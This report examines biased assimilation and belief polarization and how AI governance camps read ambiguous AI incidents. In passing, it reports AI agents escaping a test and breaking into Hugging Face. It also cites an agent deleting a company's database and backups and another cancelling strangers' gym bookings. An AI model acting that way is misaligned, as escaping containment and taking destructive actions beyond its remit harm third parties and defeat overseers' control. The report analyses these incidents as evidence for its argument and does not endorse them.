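# Biased assimilation and belief polarization in interpreting AI risk evidence

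## The question, the terms and the camps

In social psychology, biased assimilation means judging evidence as stronger when it agrees with what one already believes and weaker when it does not. Belief polarization means that people who disagree move further apart after seeing the same evidence. Both ideas came to prominence with a 1979 experiment on capital punishment. Psychologists, political scientists and philosophers have argued since then about how often people polarize and whether doing so is a mistake.

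That argument now bears on AI. Governments, companies and campaigners disagree about how dangerous AI is and about how, or whether, countries should govern it together. Some of their evidence comes from incidents in which an AI system did something its developers had not intended. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, OpenAI called the event a "warning shot" for the world, The Indian Express reported. An incident like this can settle the dispute only if the camps draw roughly the same conclusion from it, and anyone who expects the next accident to win over the other side is assuming that they will. The question is whether the camps move apart, move together or stay put when the facts of an incident allow more than one reading.

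### The terms

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, described biased assimilation as a double standard in which people take "confirming" evidence at face value and subject "disconfirming" evidence to criticism. For example, someone who already thinks AI is dangerous might skim an alarming incident report and believe it, then spend an hour looking for flaws in a reassuring one. The philosopher Thomas Kelly points out that people who do this seem to give unwelcome evidence more attention than welcome evidence (Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*).

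In Kelly's example of belief polarization, one person believes that the death penalty deters murder and another believes that it does not. Both read the same mixed set of studies, and each becomes more confident. The 1979 literature uses the term "attitude polarization" for this. Hardening means that a camp holds its existing position more strongly or more extremely after an event and, unlike polarization, it does not require two camps.

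Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion rather than an accurate one. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, give the example of a coffee drinker who hears that coffee harms her health and resists the news because she enjoys her coffee. Motivated reasoning is one possible cause of biased assimilation. Another is her prior, the probability she gave the claim before she saw the new evidence. If everything she had read said that coffee was harmless, she might doubt the news even if she didn't enjoy coffee. Hutmacher and colleagues stress that the two causes are hard to separate because people so often already believe what they want to be true. It is also hard to tell why an AI company's employee dismisses an incident if he owns shares in the company and has watched its systems behave well for years.

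In parallel updating, both sides move in the direction of the evidence by similar amounts, so the distance between them remains. This report uses the term as the political scientist Alexander Coppock does in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021). In an example he gave Yale Alumni Magazine, the news that free school lunches lower the dropout rate makes both supporters and opponents of the policy a little more favorable to it, and they go on disagreeing. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, use the phrase more loosely, for any case in which two people move the same way.

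The backfire effect occurs when contrary evidence makes a person believe the original claim more strongly, as when someone convinced that American troops found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq reads a correction and becomes more certain that they did. Brendan Nyhan, who reported the effect with Jason Reifler in two of five experiments, now describes it as "extremely rare in practice" (Nyhan, 2021, *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*). Polarization can occur without backfire, because two sides can move further apart if each accepts only the parts of a mixed body of evidence that support its view.

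### Four outcomes

Suppose Ana and Ben each estimate the probability that an AI company will lose control of one of its systems within ten years, causing serious harm. Ana says 70 percent and Ben says 20. Both then read the same incident report, half of it alarming and half reassuring. Ana finds the alarming half convincing and the reassuring half weak, and Ben finds the reverse. The table shows four possible results, with invented numbers.

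| Outcome | Ana, before and after | Ben, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| They rate the evidence differently but do not move | 70 → 70 | 20 → 20 | 50 → 50 |
| They move in the same direction | 70 → 80 | 20 → 30 | 50 → 50 |
| They move closer | 70 → 60 | 20 → 30 | 50 → 30 |
| They move apart | 70 → 80 | 20 → 10 | 50 → 70 |

Only the last row shows polarization. Ana and Ben disagree in all four rows about which half of the report is any good, so biased assimilation is compatible with every outcome in the table, including the one in which their views end up closer. A researcher who wants to know whether people polarized has to ask what they believe as well as how they judge the evidence. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, had people judge the quality and persuasiveness of studies on capital punishment, and also recorded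 their views on the penalty itself, before and after, on seven-point scales. A journalist who collects the camps' reactions to an AI incident has only the judgments of quality. She would need to know what people believed before the incident to learn whether anyone's beliefs had changed.

Jern and colleagues offer a simple test of direction, which is to multiply Ana's change by Ben's. The product is positive if they moved the same way (10 × 10 in the second row) and negative if they moved in opposite directions. If it is negative, they converged if the gap between them narrowed and diverged if it widened.

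A wider gap between two people's beliefs does not by itself show polarization. Suppose Cara gives a claim a 10 percent chance of being true and Dan gives it 50 percent, and both think an incident is twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. After the incident, the rules of probability take Cara to about 18 percent and Dan to about 67. The gap grows from 40 points to more than 48, although they read the evidence identically and both became more confident in the claim. So a wider gap counts as polarization here only when one side has gone up and the other down.

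It also matters which belief the researcher measures. Nyhan reviews studies in which people accepted an unwelcome fact and then assigned blame for it in line with their politics. In the AI dispute, two camps might update in parallel, both coming to think it more likely that AI agents will escape their tests, and still disagree exactly as before about whether a treaty would help.

People with no prior view also need separate treatment. A psychology paper, *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguishes between moving from a moderate position to an extreme one, which it treats as genuine polarization, and moving from neutral to moderate, which it calls "articulating a position". AI risk is a new subject, so someone reading a survey could easily mistake people forming their first opinion for people hardening an existing one.

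### The governance camps

A governance camp is a loose group whose members share a view on how dangerous AI is and on whether and how countries should govern it together. Four camps are relevant here.

Treaty advocates want states to accept binding limits on the most advanced AI, with inspection or technical monitoring to verify compliance. Their reasoning starts from competition. The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction* describes how organizations feel compelled to follow once others deploy capable but risky AI, and how nations may put speed before safety when they fear losing a strategic advantage. If that is right, a voluntary promise lasts only until a rival breaks it. Verification is meant to let each side hold back without trusting the other.

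A second group expects AI to behave like earlier technologies. Its best-known statement is the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, summarizes their case. They expect transformative effects to come slowly, because inventing a method, building applications on it and getting people to adopt them happen on different timescales. They also expect control to stay mainly with people and organizations, and a growing share of human work to consist of exercising that control. They consider the idea of "superintelligent" AI incoherent in its usual form. This group looks first to the institutions that deploy AI and sees little reason to build a new world order around the technology.

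Others accept that AI could do catastrophic harm but still oppose a global regime because they fear the regime more. An authority that could stop a dangerous project anywhere would have to monitor data centers worldwide, and whoever ran it would hold extraordinary power over everyone else. These opponents also worry that if careful countries stop and a less careful rival cheats, the rival will build the dangerous system anyway and control it.

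The last camp gives priority to present harms and to holding companies accountable for them. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University's Refugee Law Lab, told The Indian Express that "catastrophic framing relocates regulation into the future tense". She argues that companies call their systems autonomous when a harm is spectacular and mere tools when it is mundane, and that both descriptions shift responsibility away from the company.

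These groupings are rough and overlap. According to the same newspaper, Narayanan and Kapoor also want companies to be responsible for harm their agents cause, even unintentionally, which puts them close to Molnar. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, who have usually taken different sides on regulation, had all called for slower development by September 2026. The camps are also answering different questions. Treaty advocates and those who fear a global regime can disagree about the remedy even when they agree about the danger, so an incident that persuaded both that AI is more dangerous than they had thought would not resolve their disagreement.

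### What makes an incident ambiguous

An ambiguous incident is an event involving an AI system whose known facts fit more than one account of how dangerous AI is.

Incomplete facts are the most obvious source of ambiguity. Hugging Face reported the intrusion into its systems to the FBI before it knew who, or what, was responsible, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). People explain an event to themselves before the investigation is finished, and the essayist Rao warns that such narratives get ahead of the evidence. More facts may not remove the ambiguity entirely. One contributor to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control observes that people can know a risk exists without knowing what form it will take or recognizing it when it appears. If people haven't agreed beforehand on what would count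 as an early sign, each of them can decide afterwards whether an event was one.

Much of the information also comes from the company that built the system, which often holds the records and has an interest in how dangerous the system appears. A frightening account advertises the product's power, and a mild one keeps regulators calm. Molnar complains that if only the builders can understand a technology, only they can credibly define its risks. How a reader interprets a company's admission then depends on an auxiliary belief, a background belief that determines what a piece of evidence implies. Readers who think AI companies exaggerate danger to impress investors will take "warning shot" as marketing, while those who think companies play danger down will suppose that the truth is worse.

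A harm that somebody stopped in time is ambiguous for a different reason. It shows both that the danger was real enough to need stopping and that the safeguards, or somebody's alertness, were enough to stop it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* lists the Hugging Face breach as an indication of loss of control and says in the next sentence that Hugging Face detected and contained the intruder. Both statements are true, and a camp can cite either to support its view.

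Finally, it may be unclear whether the system or its operators failed. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, describe an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task and ended up deleting a company's database and all its backups, and another that got its user into a full gym class by canceling other people's reservations. Each agent completed its task. One can blame the agent for going too far, the people who let it reach the backups, or the instruction, which left out what any human assistant would have understood. Where the blame falls affects policy. According to The Indian Express, weak containment calls for better security, and badly specified objectives call for better alignment, meaning work to make systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. The case for slowing development becomes much stronger only if systems begin to defeat serious attempts to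 control them. The newspaper also cites the Cambridge researcher Eryk Salvaggio, who argues that words such as "rogue" and "scheming" imply intentions that the behavior may not establish.

An ambiguous incident differs somewhat from the evidence in most of the experiments. Jern and colleagues list eight earlier studies in which people's beliefs moved apart, and six of them used mixed evidence, meaning two studies, theories or sets of arguments that supported opposite conclusions. An incident is a single set of facts, and people don't agree on which conclusion it supports. That may increase bias, since Hutmacher and colleagues report that motivated reasoning seems particularly common when information is open to interpretation and easy to distort. Researchers have defended three views that bear on whether the camps then move apart.

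Lord and colleagues hold that mixed evidence strengthens existing opinions, because each side finds more support in it for its own view than is warranted. Coppock holds that opposing sides mostly move a short way in the same direction, towards the evidence, and remain about as far apart as before. Jern and colleagues, and more recently *Change my view*, hold that moving apart can be reasonable, because two people with different background beliefs may reason correctly from the same facts to opposite conclusions.

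## The view that mixed evidence hardens opinion

Lord and colleagues predicted that even a random assortment of results would make both sides of a dispute surer of their views and drive them further apart, whereas most people would expect inconclusive research to make both sides a little less sure. This view implies that an ambiguous AI incident will make treaty advocates more supportive of a treaty and their opponents more dismissive, and that a series of such incidents will push the two sides even further apart.

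### The 1979 experiment

Lord and colleagues first surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates in class. Three of the questions covered whether the student supported capital punishment, whether the student thought it deterred murder, and whether the student thought the relevant research backed up their view. They then selected 48 students with strong, consistent answers, 24 in favor and 24 opposed. Guess and Coppock (2020), who repeated the experiment online in 2014, describe the rest of the procedure.

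Students first received a card stating only the result of a study of capital punishment. They rated, on scales from −8 to 8, how much this result had changed their attitude to the death penalty and their belief in its deterrent effect. A second card described the study's methods, with some criticisms and replies. The students then rated, again from −8 to 8, how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing the evidence was, wrote a short essay explaining these ratings, and rated the change in their views once more. They repeated the procedure with a second study that reached the opposite conclusion.

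Both studies were made up, one following murder rates over time and the other comparing states with and without the death penalty. Which study supported the death penalty, and which conclusion came first, varied by session. Even a justified distrust of one method, such as comparing states, can't explain why the two sides preferred different studies, because each method supported the death penalty in some sessions and counted against it in others.

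The students had to judge materials like those Guess and Coppock adapted for 2014. In one version, researchers compare ten pairs of neighboring states and find that in eight pairs, the state with the death penalty had more murders. Critics object that ten other pairs might have shown the reverse, so the researchers test ten new pairs and get the same result in seven. Readers who dislike the conclusion can still object that ten pairs are very few, while those who like it can point out that the researchers have answered their critics.

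The table gives the average ratings in both experiments.

| Average rating, −8 to 8 | Supporters, on the study finding deterrence | Supporters, on the study finding none | Opponents, on the study finding deterrence | Opponents, on the study finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well done, 1979 | 1.5 | −1.6 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| How convincing, 1979 | 1.4 | −1.8 | −2.1 | 0.1 |
| How well done, 2014 | 4.02 | 0.78 | −0.56 | 2.25 |
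| How convincing, 2014 | 4.00 | −0.10 | −1.54 | 0.68 |

In 1979, supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the study they agreed with 3.1 points higher than that of the other, and opponents rated theirs 1.8 points higher. In 2014, 118 adults online saw the same mixture of evidence, and their ratings differed in much the same way as those of the Stanford students in 1979. Biased assimilation, meaning this gap in ratings, is therefore a solid finding. It is less clear that people take welcome evidence at face value, because the opponents in 1979 rated even the study on their own side slightly below the middle of the scale.

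After reading only the results, both groups reported changing their views in the direction of the evidence. Supporters reported moving 1.3 points towards capital punishment and opponents 0.4 points towards it after the study that found deterrence, and 0.7 and 0.9 points away from it after the other study. But once they had read the methods and criticisms, supporters reported moving towards capital punishment and opponents away from it, whichever study they had read. Across both studies, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points in favor and opponents 1.7 points against. Their reported beliefs about deterrence shifted in the same directions, by 1.4 and 1.8 points.

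In the 2014 repetition, the two groups reported moving about three points in opposite directions after seeing the results alone, before they had seen any criticism. This gives little support to the idea that detail drives people apart, or that the camps in the AI dispute would agree about a headline and disagree over the technical report. In both experiments, these figures record how much people said they had changed, which critics argue is a poor guide to how much they did change. The experimenters measured the difference in the ratings directly, but the conclusion that the two sides ended up further apart is inferred from these self-reports.

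### Harder scrutiny of unwelcome arguments

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, proposed an explanation of how people come to judge the same study so differently. In their account, reading an argument automatically brings to mind some of what a person already believes about the subject. If the argument fits those beliefs, she examines it no further. If it conflicts with them, she searches her memory for something to use against it, and whatever she finds lowers her opinion of the argument.

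Edwards and Smith expected people to spend more time on unwelcome arguments and to have more thoughts about them, most of them objections. A simpler explanation is that supporters of a policy happen to know more arguments for it than against it, so more of the arguments that come to mind favor it. If that were the whole explanation, people should have about as many thoughts about a welcome argument as about an unwelcome one.

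Edwards and Smith first asked 112 students at the University of Michigan for their views on 45 statements. Four to six weeks later, 54 students read short arguments on seven of the issues, one for each side. Each argument had a single premise and a conclusion, for instance that the death penalty should be abolished because innocent people might be sentenced to death. They told the students to judge only whether the conclusion followed from the premise, whatever they thought of the conclusion. A computer timed the students' reading.

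The students who held strong views did not manage this. On five of the seven issues, they rated unwelcome arguments about half as strong as welcome ones and spent significantly longer reading the unwelcome ones. Afterwards each student had three minutes to write down whatever came to mind about one of the two conclusions on each issue. Students clearly wrote down more thoughts about unwelcome conclusions on three issues, and on five they raised significantly more objections than students who agreed with the same conclusions. Some students listed the same objection twice in different words, although they had been told to list different ones.

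The two exceptions were the execution of murderers under sixteen and random alcohol checks on drivers. The students said they knew least about these issues and had fairly weak feelings about them, and Edwards and Smith suggest that they had less reason to resist the arguments. Much of the public may be in a similar position on the international governance of AI, while members of the governance camps are more like the students arguing about abortion.

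Strong feelings seemed to make the bias worse. In a second experiment, Edwards and Smith had 85 students at Brown University read the argument against the death penalty. They chose students with similar scores on a test of facts about the subject, to separate the effect of feeling from that of knowledge. Supporters of the death penalty rated the argument weaker than opponents did, and the supporters with the strongest feelings rated it weakest, although the statistical evidence for this extra effect was modest.

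Edwards and Smith describe polarization as a logical consequence of the difference in ratings, but it does not necessarily follow. Guess and Coppock point out that someone can call a study shoddy and still be slightly influenced by it. Edwards and Smith recorded the students' reading times, thoughts and ratings of strength, but did not ask them afterwards whether they had changed their minds about abortion.

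### Motivated skepticism

In Edwards and Smith's account, a conflict with an existing belief is enough to make people search for objections to an argument, even if they have nothing at stake. Edwards and Smith left open whether people also search because they want the argument to fail.

Some experiments suggest that people are more critical of evidence they don't want to believe. Edwards and Smith describe one by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which men and women read an argument that caffeine was linked to a disease that occurs only in women. Presumably neither group knew much about the disease, yet the women found the argument weaker than the men did. In another experiment, Peter Ditto and David Lopez led some people to believe that they lacked an enzyme and were therefore more likely to develop disorders of the pancreas. These people were more likely than others to challenge the accuracy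 of the test. Differences in prior beliefs can't easily explain these results, because the researchers chose topics on which people were unlikely to have any.

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) looked for the same tendency in politics. In two experiments on affirmative action and gun control, they asked people to set their feelings aside and judge the arguments objectively. People still rated the arguments on their own side as stronger, argued against the opposing ones and accepted the supporting ones uncritically. Those with the strongest views and the most political knowledge spent roughly 25 to 50 percent longer on opposing arguments, and used most of the extra time to criticize them. When they could choose whose arguments to read, they tended to choose their own side's.

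Taber and Lodge also measured attitudes before and after, and found that people's views had become more extreme, especially among the committed and the knowledgeable. Their study matters more to the case for hardening than the work on reading times because it connects how people treat arguments to a change in what they believe. Participants could also choose their sources, much as people do after an AI incident. Almost everyone chooses whose account of a breach to read, so a treaty advocate who reads two accounts by fellow advocates has seen different evidence from an opponent who reads two by skeptics. Any resulting polarization would come partly from what people chose to read and only partly from biased judgment of shared evidence.

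### Protecting one's place in a group

A person's opinion about nuclear power has almost no effect on how many reactors her country builds, but it may greatly affect how her friends regard her. Dan Kahan, a law professor who leads the Cultural Cognition Project, argues that people therefore tend to judge risks in whatever way suits their group. Kahan and his colleagues describe people's values on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. Hierarchical individualists tend to be relaxed about the risks of technology and industry, while egalitarian communitarians tend to worry about them.

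Nanotechnology was a good subject for testing this idea because so few people knew anything about it. In polls, most of the minority who claimed to know a lot about it thought its benefits outweighed its risks, and some commentators concluded that everyone else would come to agree as they learned more. Kahan and colleagues tested this "familiarity hypothesis" in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) by giving some participants balanced information about the risks and benefits and others none.

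*Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, a Cultural Cognition Project study of 1,850 people, found that a balanced account of nanotechnology moved readers in different directions. Compared with people who had received no information, hierarchical individualists who read the account were more inclined to think that benefits would predominate, and egalitarian communitarians were more inclined to think that risks would. In polls, people who had read about nanotechnology were more likely to approve of it because people who liked technology were more likely to do both, not because the reading had led them to approve.

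Kahan told the Nanotechnology Project that liberals and conservatives polarized as well. His colleague John Gastil thought that once nanotechnology became prominent, it might divide people as nuclear power and climate change had.

This experiment improves on the 1979 one by including a comparison group that read nothing, so it does not rely on people's own reports of how far they have moved. But Kahan and colleagues compared different people with and without information, and most of them had no settled view to harden, so they may have been stating a position for the first time. For AI, the result is most relevant to the many people who have not yet joined a camp, and it suggests that a careful, balanced briefing after an incident could divide them into camps. The researchers measured people's values and risk judgments, and inferred that people were protecting their standing in a group. But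 an egalitarian who distrusts industry because of its record would have given the same answers.

In 2017 Kahan and his colleagues reported an experiment on what they called motivated numeracy. About 1,100 American adults looked at a small table of results. In one version, the table showed a trial of a skin cream in which 223 of the 298 patients who used the cream got better, as did 107 of the 128 who did not. The right conclusion is that the cream made things worse, because only 75 percent of users improved, compared with 84 percent of non-users. At a glance, though, the larger count of 223 can make the cream look effective. In another version, the same kind of table showed whether crime had gone up or down in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns.

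People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun control question, their skill helped mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate Democrats and Republicans disagreed most. Kahan and colleagues suggested that people accept a first impression they like and do the arithmetic only when they don't like it. If this were generally true, it would be bad for AI governance, because the most technically able people in each camp would be the hardest to bring together.

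Kahan and Ellen Peters, one of his co-authors, reported replicating the result, but other researchers have mostly failed to find that skill with numbers makes political bias worse. It doesn't seem to make people much less biased either. These mixed results are a reason to be careful with Taber and Lodge's finding about politically knowledgeable people, and they give only weak support for expecting an incident to divide AI experts more than other people.

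### How much bias it takes

None of these experiments followed people through a long series of events. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, built a mathematical model of what would happen if they did. They start from an older model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which each person repeatedly moves to a weighted average of her own opinion and other people's. Then they let her give extra weight to whatever agrees with her. For one person facing a fixed set of sources, such as the news media, the rule is

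$$x_{\text{new}} = \frac{w\,x + x^{b}\,s}{w + x^{b}\,s + (1-x)^{b}\,(1-s)}$$

The symbols have the following meanings.

- *x* is her present opinion, from 0 (complete support for one side) to 1 (complete support for the other).
- *s* is the average opinion of her sources on the same scale, so that 0.5 means perfectly mixed evidence.
- *w* is the weight she gives to the opinion she already holds.
- *b* is her bias. At 0 she treats all evidence alike, and the rule becomes DeGroot's average.

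Ana's estimate of a 70 percent chance of a serious loss of control and Ben's estimate of 20 percent correspond to opinions of 0.7 and 0.2. If the evidence is perfectly mixed (*s* = 0.5), *w* is 1 and both have a bias of 2, Ana multiplies the alarming evidence by 0.7², or 0.49, and the reassuring evidence by 0.3², or 0.09. The alarming half therefore contributes 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.245, and the reassuring half 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.045. Her new opinion is (0.7 + 0.245) ÷ (1 + 0.245 + 0.045), or about 0.73. The same calculation takes Ben from 0.20 to about 0.16. The table shows results for other levels of bias.

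| Bias | Ana, before and after | Ben, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 → 60 | 20 → 35 | 50 → 25 |
| 1 | 70 → 70 | 20 → 20 | 50 → 50 |
| 2 | 70 → 73 | 20 → 16 | 50 → 57 |

With a bias above 1, more of the same evidence keeps pushing Ana towards complete certainty and Ben towards complete denial. Dandekar and colleagues prove that there is a threshold opinion and that each person's opinion moves further from it. The threshold is 0.5 when the evidence is perfectly mixed and shifts when the evidence is more one-sided. With a bias of 2, it is 1 − *s*, so if 85 percent of the evidence were alarming, anyone who started above 15 percent would become more alarmed, including Ben. Even strongly biased people can therefore move the same way after a clear enough incident. The prediction that they will move apart depends on the evidence being mixed.

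In the full model, people also learn from one another. Dandekar and colleagues measure disagreement by adding up the squared differences between the opinions of people who know each other, weighting closer ties more heavily. They call a process polarizing if this total ends higher than it began. In a network where people mostly listen to those who are like them, the groups polarize if bias is 1 or more. Below 1, they either reach consensus or go on disagreeing, depending on how strongly each group keeps to itself. Without biased assimilation (a bias of zero), disagreement can persist but never grows, even when people listen almost entirely to their own side.

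These are theorems about the equation. Dandekar and colleagues designed it to reproduce what Lord and colleagues had reported, and did not estimate anyone's bias. A rough comparison suggests that a bias of 1 is high. With that bias, someone at 70 percent would give alarming evidence more than twice the weight of reassuring evidence, and someone at 90 percent would give it nine times the weight. Edwards and Smith's students, whose views were strong, rated unwelcome arguments about half as strong as welcome ones. If those ratings can be read as weights, which is a large assumption, someone at 90 percent would have a bias of about 0.3. People with that much bias would disagree for a long time, but mixed evidence would slowly bring their views together.

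### Why AI risk might be worse

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who used to study how cognitive biases arise in the brain, thinks that small laboratory effects understate the problem in his field. He accepts that each effect is modest and that backfire is rare. But he argues that people form a view about AI risk through a long series of judgments, that bias can enter at each one, and that the biases mostly push in the same direction and multiply.

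Part of the argument is that someone predicting the effects of AI systems nobody has built gets almost no quick, clear feedback, so a mistaken belief can go uncorrected for years. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had disagreed about when to trust expert intuition, concluded together that it works in fields with stable patterns, plenty of practice and quick, clear feedback. These fields include chess and firefighting but not long-range geopolitical forecasting.

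Herd also points to the length of the reasoning. A researcher has to choose how to frame the question before she looks at the evidence. Herd compares analyses by Joe Carlsmith and Nate Soares. Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause a disaster, and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5 percent. Soares listed things that must all go right to avoid one, and put the probability of disaster above 90 percent. Herd thinks these framings contributed to the conclusions, because an outcome tends to look unlikely when it depends on a long list of conditions. The researcher then has to decide what to read, judge how good it is and remember it later. At each stage she also relies on people she trusts, who have biases of their own.

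Herd supposes that bias multiplies the odds a typical thinker gives her favored conclusion by 1.25 when she chooses a frame, 1.9 when she chooses what to read, 1.12 when she evaluates it and 1.1 when she remembers it. He then adds four similar factors for the influence of other people. The product of all eight is about 9, which he reduces to 6.6 because the biases will not always point the same way. The typical thinker would then feel about 86 percent sure of a conclusion that deserves even odds. Someone who takes great care to correct for bias would feel 58 percent sure.

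Herd took only three of his factors from experiments, which measured how people choose, rate and remember evidence, mostly about politics and other familiar subjects. He found no usable measurements of the effect of framing, and he guessed that social influence is about as strong as a person's own bias. He also assumed that when people rate a study whose conclusion they like 12 percent higher, the effect is the same as making the evidence 12 percent stronger. No one has followed a person's reasoning about AI from the first choice of frame to the final opinion, so the claim that the biases multiply is also an inference.

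Even if the multiplication is right, it explains why people in different camps might be overconfident, but not how they will respond to the next incident. An overconfident person could harden her view further after an ambiguous incident, or she could already be so sure of it that the incident barely changes her mind.

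## The view that opposing sides mostly move in the same direction

Lord and colleagues asked students to estimate how far their opinions had moved, and had no comparison group that read nothing. Researchers who have since measured opinions directly and added a comparison group usually find that supporters and opponents of a policy shift a little in the same direction. If the governance camps behave this way, an alarming incident should make treaty advocates and their opponents somewhat more worried but leave them about as far apart as before.

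### Reported change and measured change

Suppose researchers ask people to rate their support for an AI treaty from 1 to 7, and ask them again a week later. In between, some of them read a mixed report about an AI incident. The researchers also ask these readers how much the report changed their views. Reassuring news about AI that week makes everyone slightly less keen on a treaty. The numbers are invented.

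| Measure | Treaty supporters | Treaty opponents | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change that readers report | +2 | −2 | The sides moved apart |
| Readers' ratings, before and after | 6 → 6 | 2 → 2 | Nobody moved |
| Non-readers' ratings, before and after | 6 → 5.5 | 2 → 1.5 | The news moved both sides down |
| Readers compared with non-readers | +0.5 | +0.5 | The report moved both sides up |

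Only the last row isolates the effect of the report, because the non-readers show where the readers would have ended up without it. The readers are wrong about how much their views changed, and the opponents are also wrong about the direction. This could easily happen, because to answer accurately a reader has to remember what she thought a week ago and compare it with what she thinks now, and it is easier to say which side she is on.

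Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, compared people's reports of how their views had changed with before-and-after ratings of those views. Their four studies used essays on capital punishment and affirmative action, and found substantial biased assimilation. On capital punishment, people reported that their views had become more extreme, especially if they already held extreme views, but the before-and-after ratings showed no polarization. On affirmative action, people did not report that their views had become more extreme.

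Miller and colleagues also found that people who rated the essays in a more biased way tended to report more change. One explanation is that a person who says "this moved me further towards my side" is partly rating the evidence again. The researchers had expected people who reported polarizing to write particularly strong essays afterwards, but those people did not. People who reported becoming less extreme did write relatively weak essays, so the self-reports carried some information.

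In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao concluded that polarization is "real but infrequent" after people read mixed evidence. They also argued that people's views change in these experiments because they think hard about the subject, whether or not they see any new evidence. If they are right, comparing opinions before and after reading is not enough to isolate the effect of the evidence, because some readers would have changed their minds after just being asked to think about the death penalty for half an hour.

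By the end of Guess and Coppock's 2014 repetition of the 1979 experiment, supporters of the death penalty said they had moved 2.6 points in favor and opponents 3.1 points against. Direct measurements of the same people's opinions gave a different result. Guess and Coppock add that nobody who has repeated the experiment with direct measurement has found polarization. But they don't think direct measurement alone settles the matter, and argue that the main flaw in the 1979 experiment was the lack of a control group.

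However, Taber and Lodge's evidence for polarization does not rest on self-reports. They suggested that earlier researchers had missed the effect because their materials were too dull to provoke a strong reaction.

### Three experiments with random assignment

Guess and Coppock define backlash as moving away from the information one receives, as when an argument for gun control makes someone less supportive of it. To look for it, they ran three experiments in which they randomly assigned what each person read or watched. They recorded everyone's views beforehand, which let them estimate the effects on supporters and opponents separately.

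The experiment on gun control began about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, in June 2016, then the largest in American history. A nationally representative sample of 2,122 people saw either no information or charts from an invented study of all fifty states. In one version, states with stricter gun laws had fewer gun accidents, assaults, homicides and suicides, and in the other they had more. Support for stricter laws was 69 percent among people who saw no information, 72 percent among those who saw the favorable charts and 62 percent among those who saw the unfavorable ones. On an index combining several questions about gun policy, neither version made a clear difference.

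In the minimum wage experiment, 1,169 people watched online videos arguing for or against an increase, or unrelated placebo videos. In the capital punishment experiment, 686 people read two research reports adapted from the 1979 materials. Each report presented evidence that the death penalty deterred crime, evidence that it did not, or inconclusive evidence, so some people read two reports on the same side and others read a mixture. The table gives the estimated shifts on seven-point scales of support, using the corrected figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*.

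| Policy and prior view | Shift after favorable information | Shift after unfavorable information |
|---|---|---|
| Higher minimum wage, opponents | +0.77 | −0.13 (not significant) |
| Higher minimum wage, people in between | +0.55 | −0.66 |
| Higher minimum wage, supporters | +0.35 | −0.48 |
| Capital punishment, opponents (per report) | +0.07 (not significant) | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Capital punishment, supporters (per report) | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.33 |

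Every shift in the table is in the direction of the information. The largest was among opponents of a higher minimum wage, who moved towards it by more than three-quarters of a point after watching videos in favor of it. If backlash were common, they should have become more opposed.

The results give less support to the idea that opposing sides move by similar amounts. Going from two reports against deterrence to two in favor would raise support for the death penalty by 0.68 points among its supporters but only 0.23 among its opponents. Some opponents may have been unable to move down because they started at the bottom of the scale. In the gun control experiment, neither set of charts detectably moved people who had answered every earlier question on the same side, either toward the evidence or away from it. Members of the governance camps probably have similarly consistent views, so the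 most likely result of a single incident report may be no visible change.

### Small steps that add up

*Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (Coppock, 2016) draws on 20 survey experiments on subjects such as immigration, free trade, global warming and the Patriot Act. People moved towards the information they received, whatever their background or starting opinion. Coppock found no group that moved the other way, even when he combined demographics and prior views. The shifts were small, averaging 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a move from 2 to 2.5 on a seven-point scale. Most lasted at least ten days, though they shrank somewhat.

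Coppock also considered the objection that people answering a quiet online survey have no reason to defend themselves. In an experiment on global warming, he put a randomly chosen group in a contentious frame of mind before giving them information, and their views still moved in the direction of that information. He also points to repeated national surveys in which Republicans and Democrats disagree about most things but shift in parallel as political conditions change.

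His explanation is that people reason roughly in line with probability theory, by taking a weighted average of their existing beliefs and what they have just learned. Strictly applied, though, a weighted average brings people's beliefs closer together. Suppose Ana and Ben again start at 70 and 20 percent, and each gives a tenth of the weight to an incident that would, on its own, suggest 90 percent. Ana goes to 72 and Ben to 27, and the gap shrinks from 50 points to 45. After ten such incidents it would be about 17 points.

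For Ana and Ben to take equal steps, Ben would have to give the incident less weight than Ana does, or think it pointed to a lower number. Guess and Coppock note that political scientists still disagree about whether unbiased learning should produce convergence or parallel movement. The two are hard to distinguish in a single experiment with small effects, but the difference would matter a great deal over a decade of AI incidents. If people converge even slightly after each incident, the camps will eventually agree about the danger. If they move in parallel, a long series of alarming incidents could persuade everyone that AI is more dangerous than they thought without bringing the camps any closer together.

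### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

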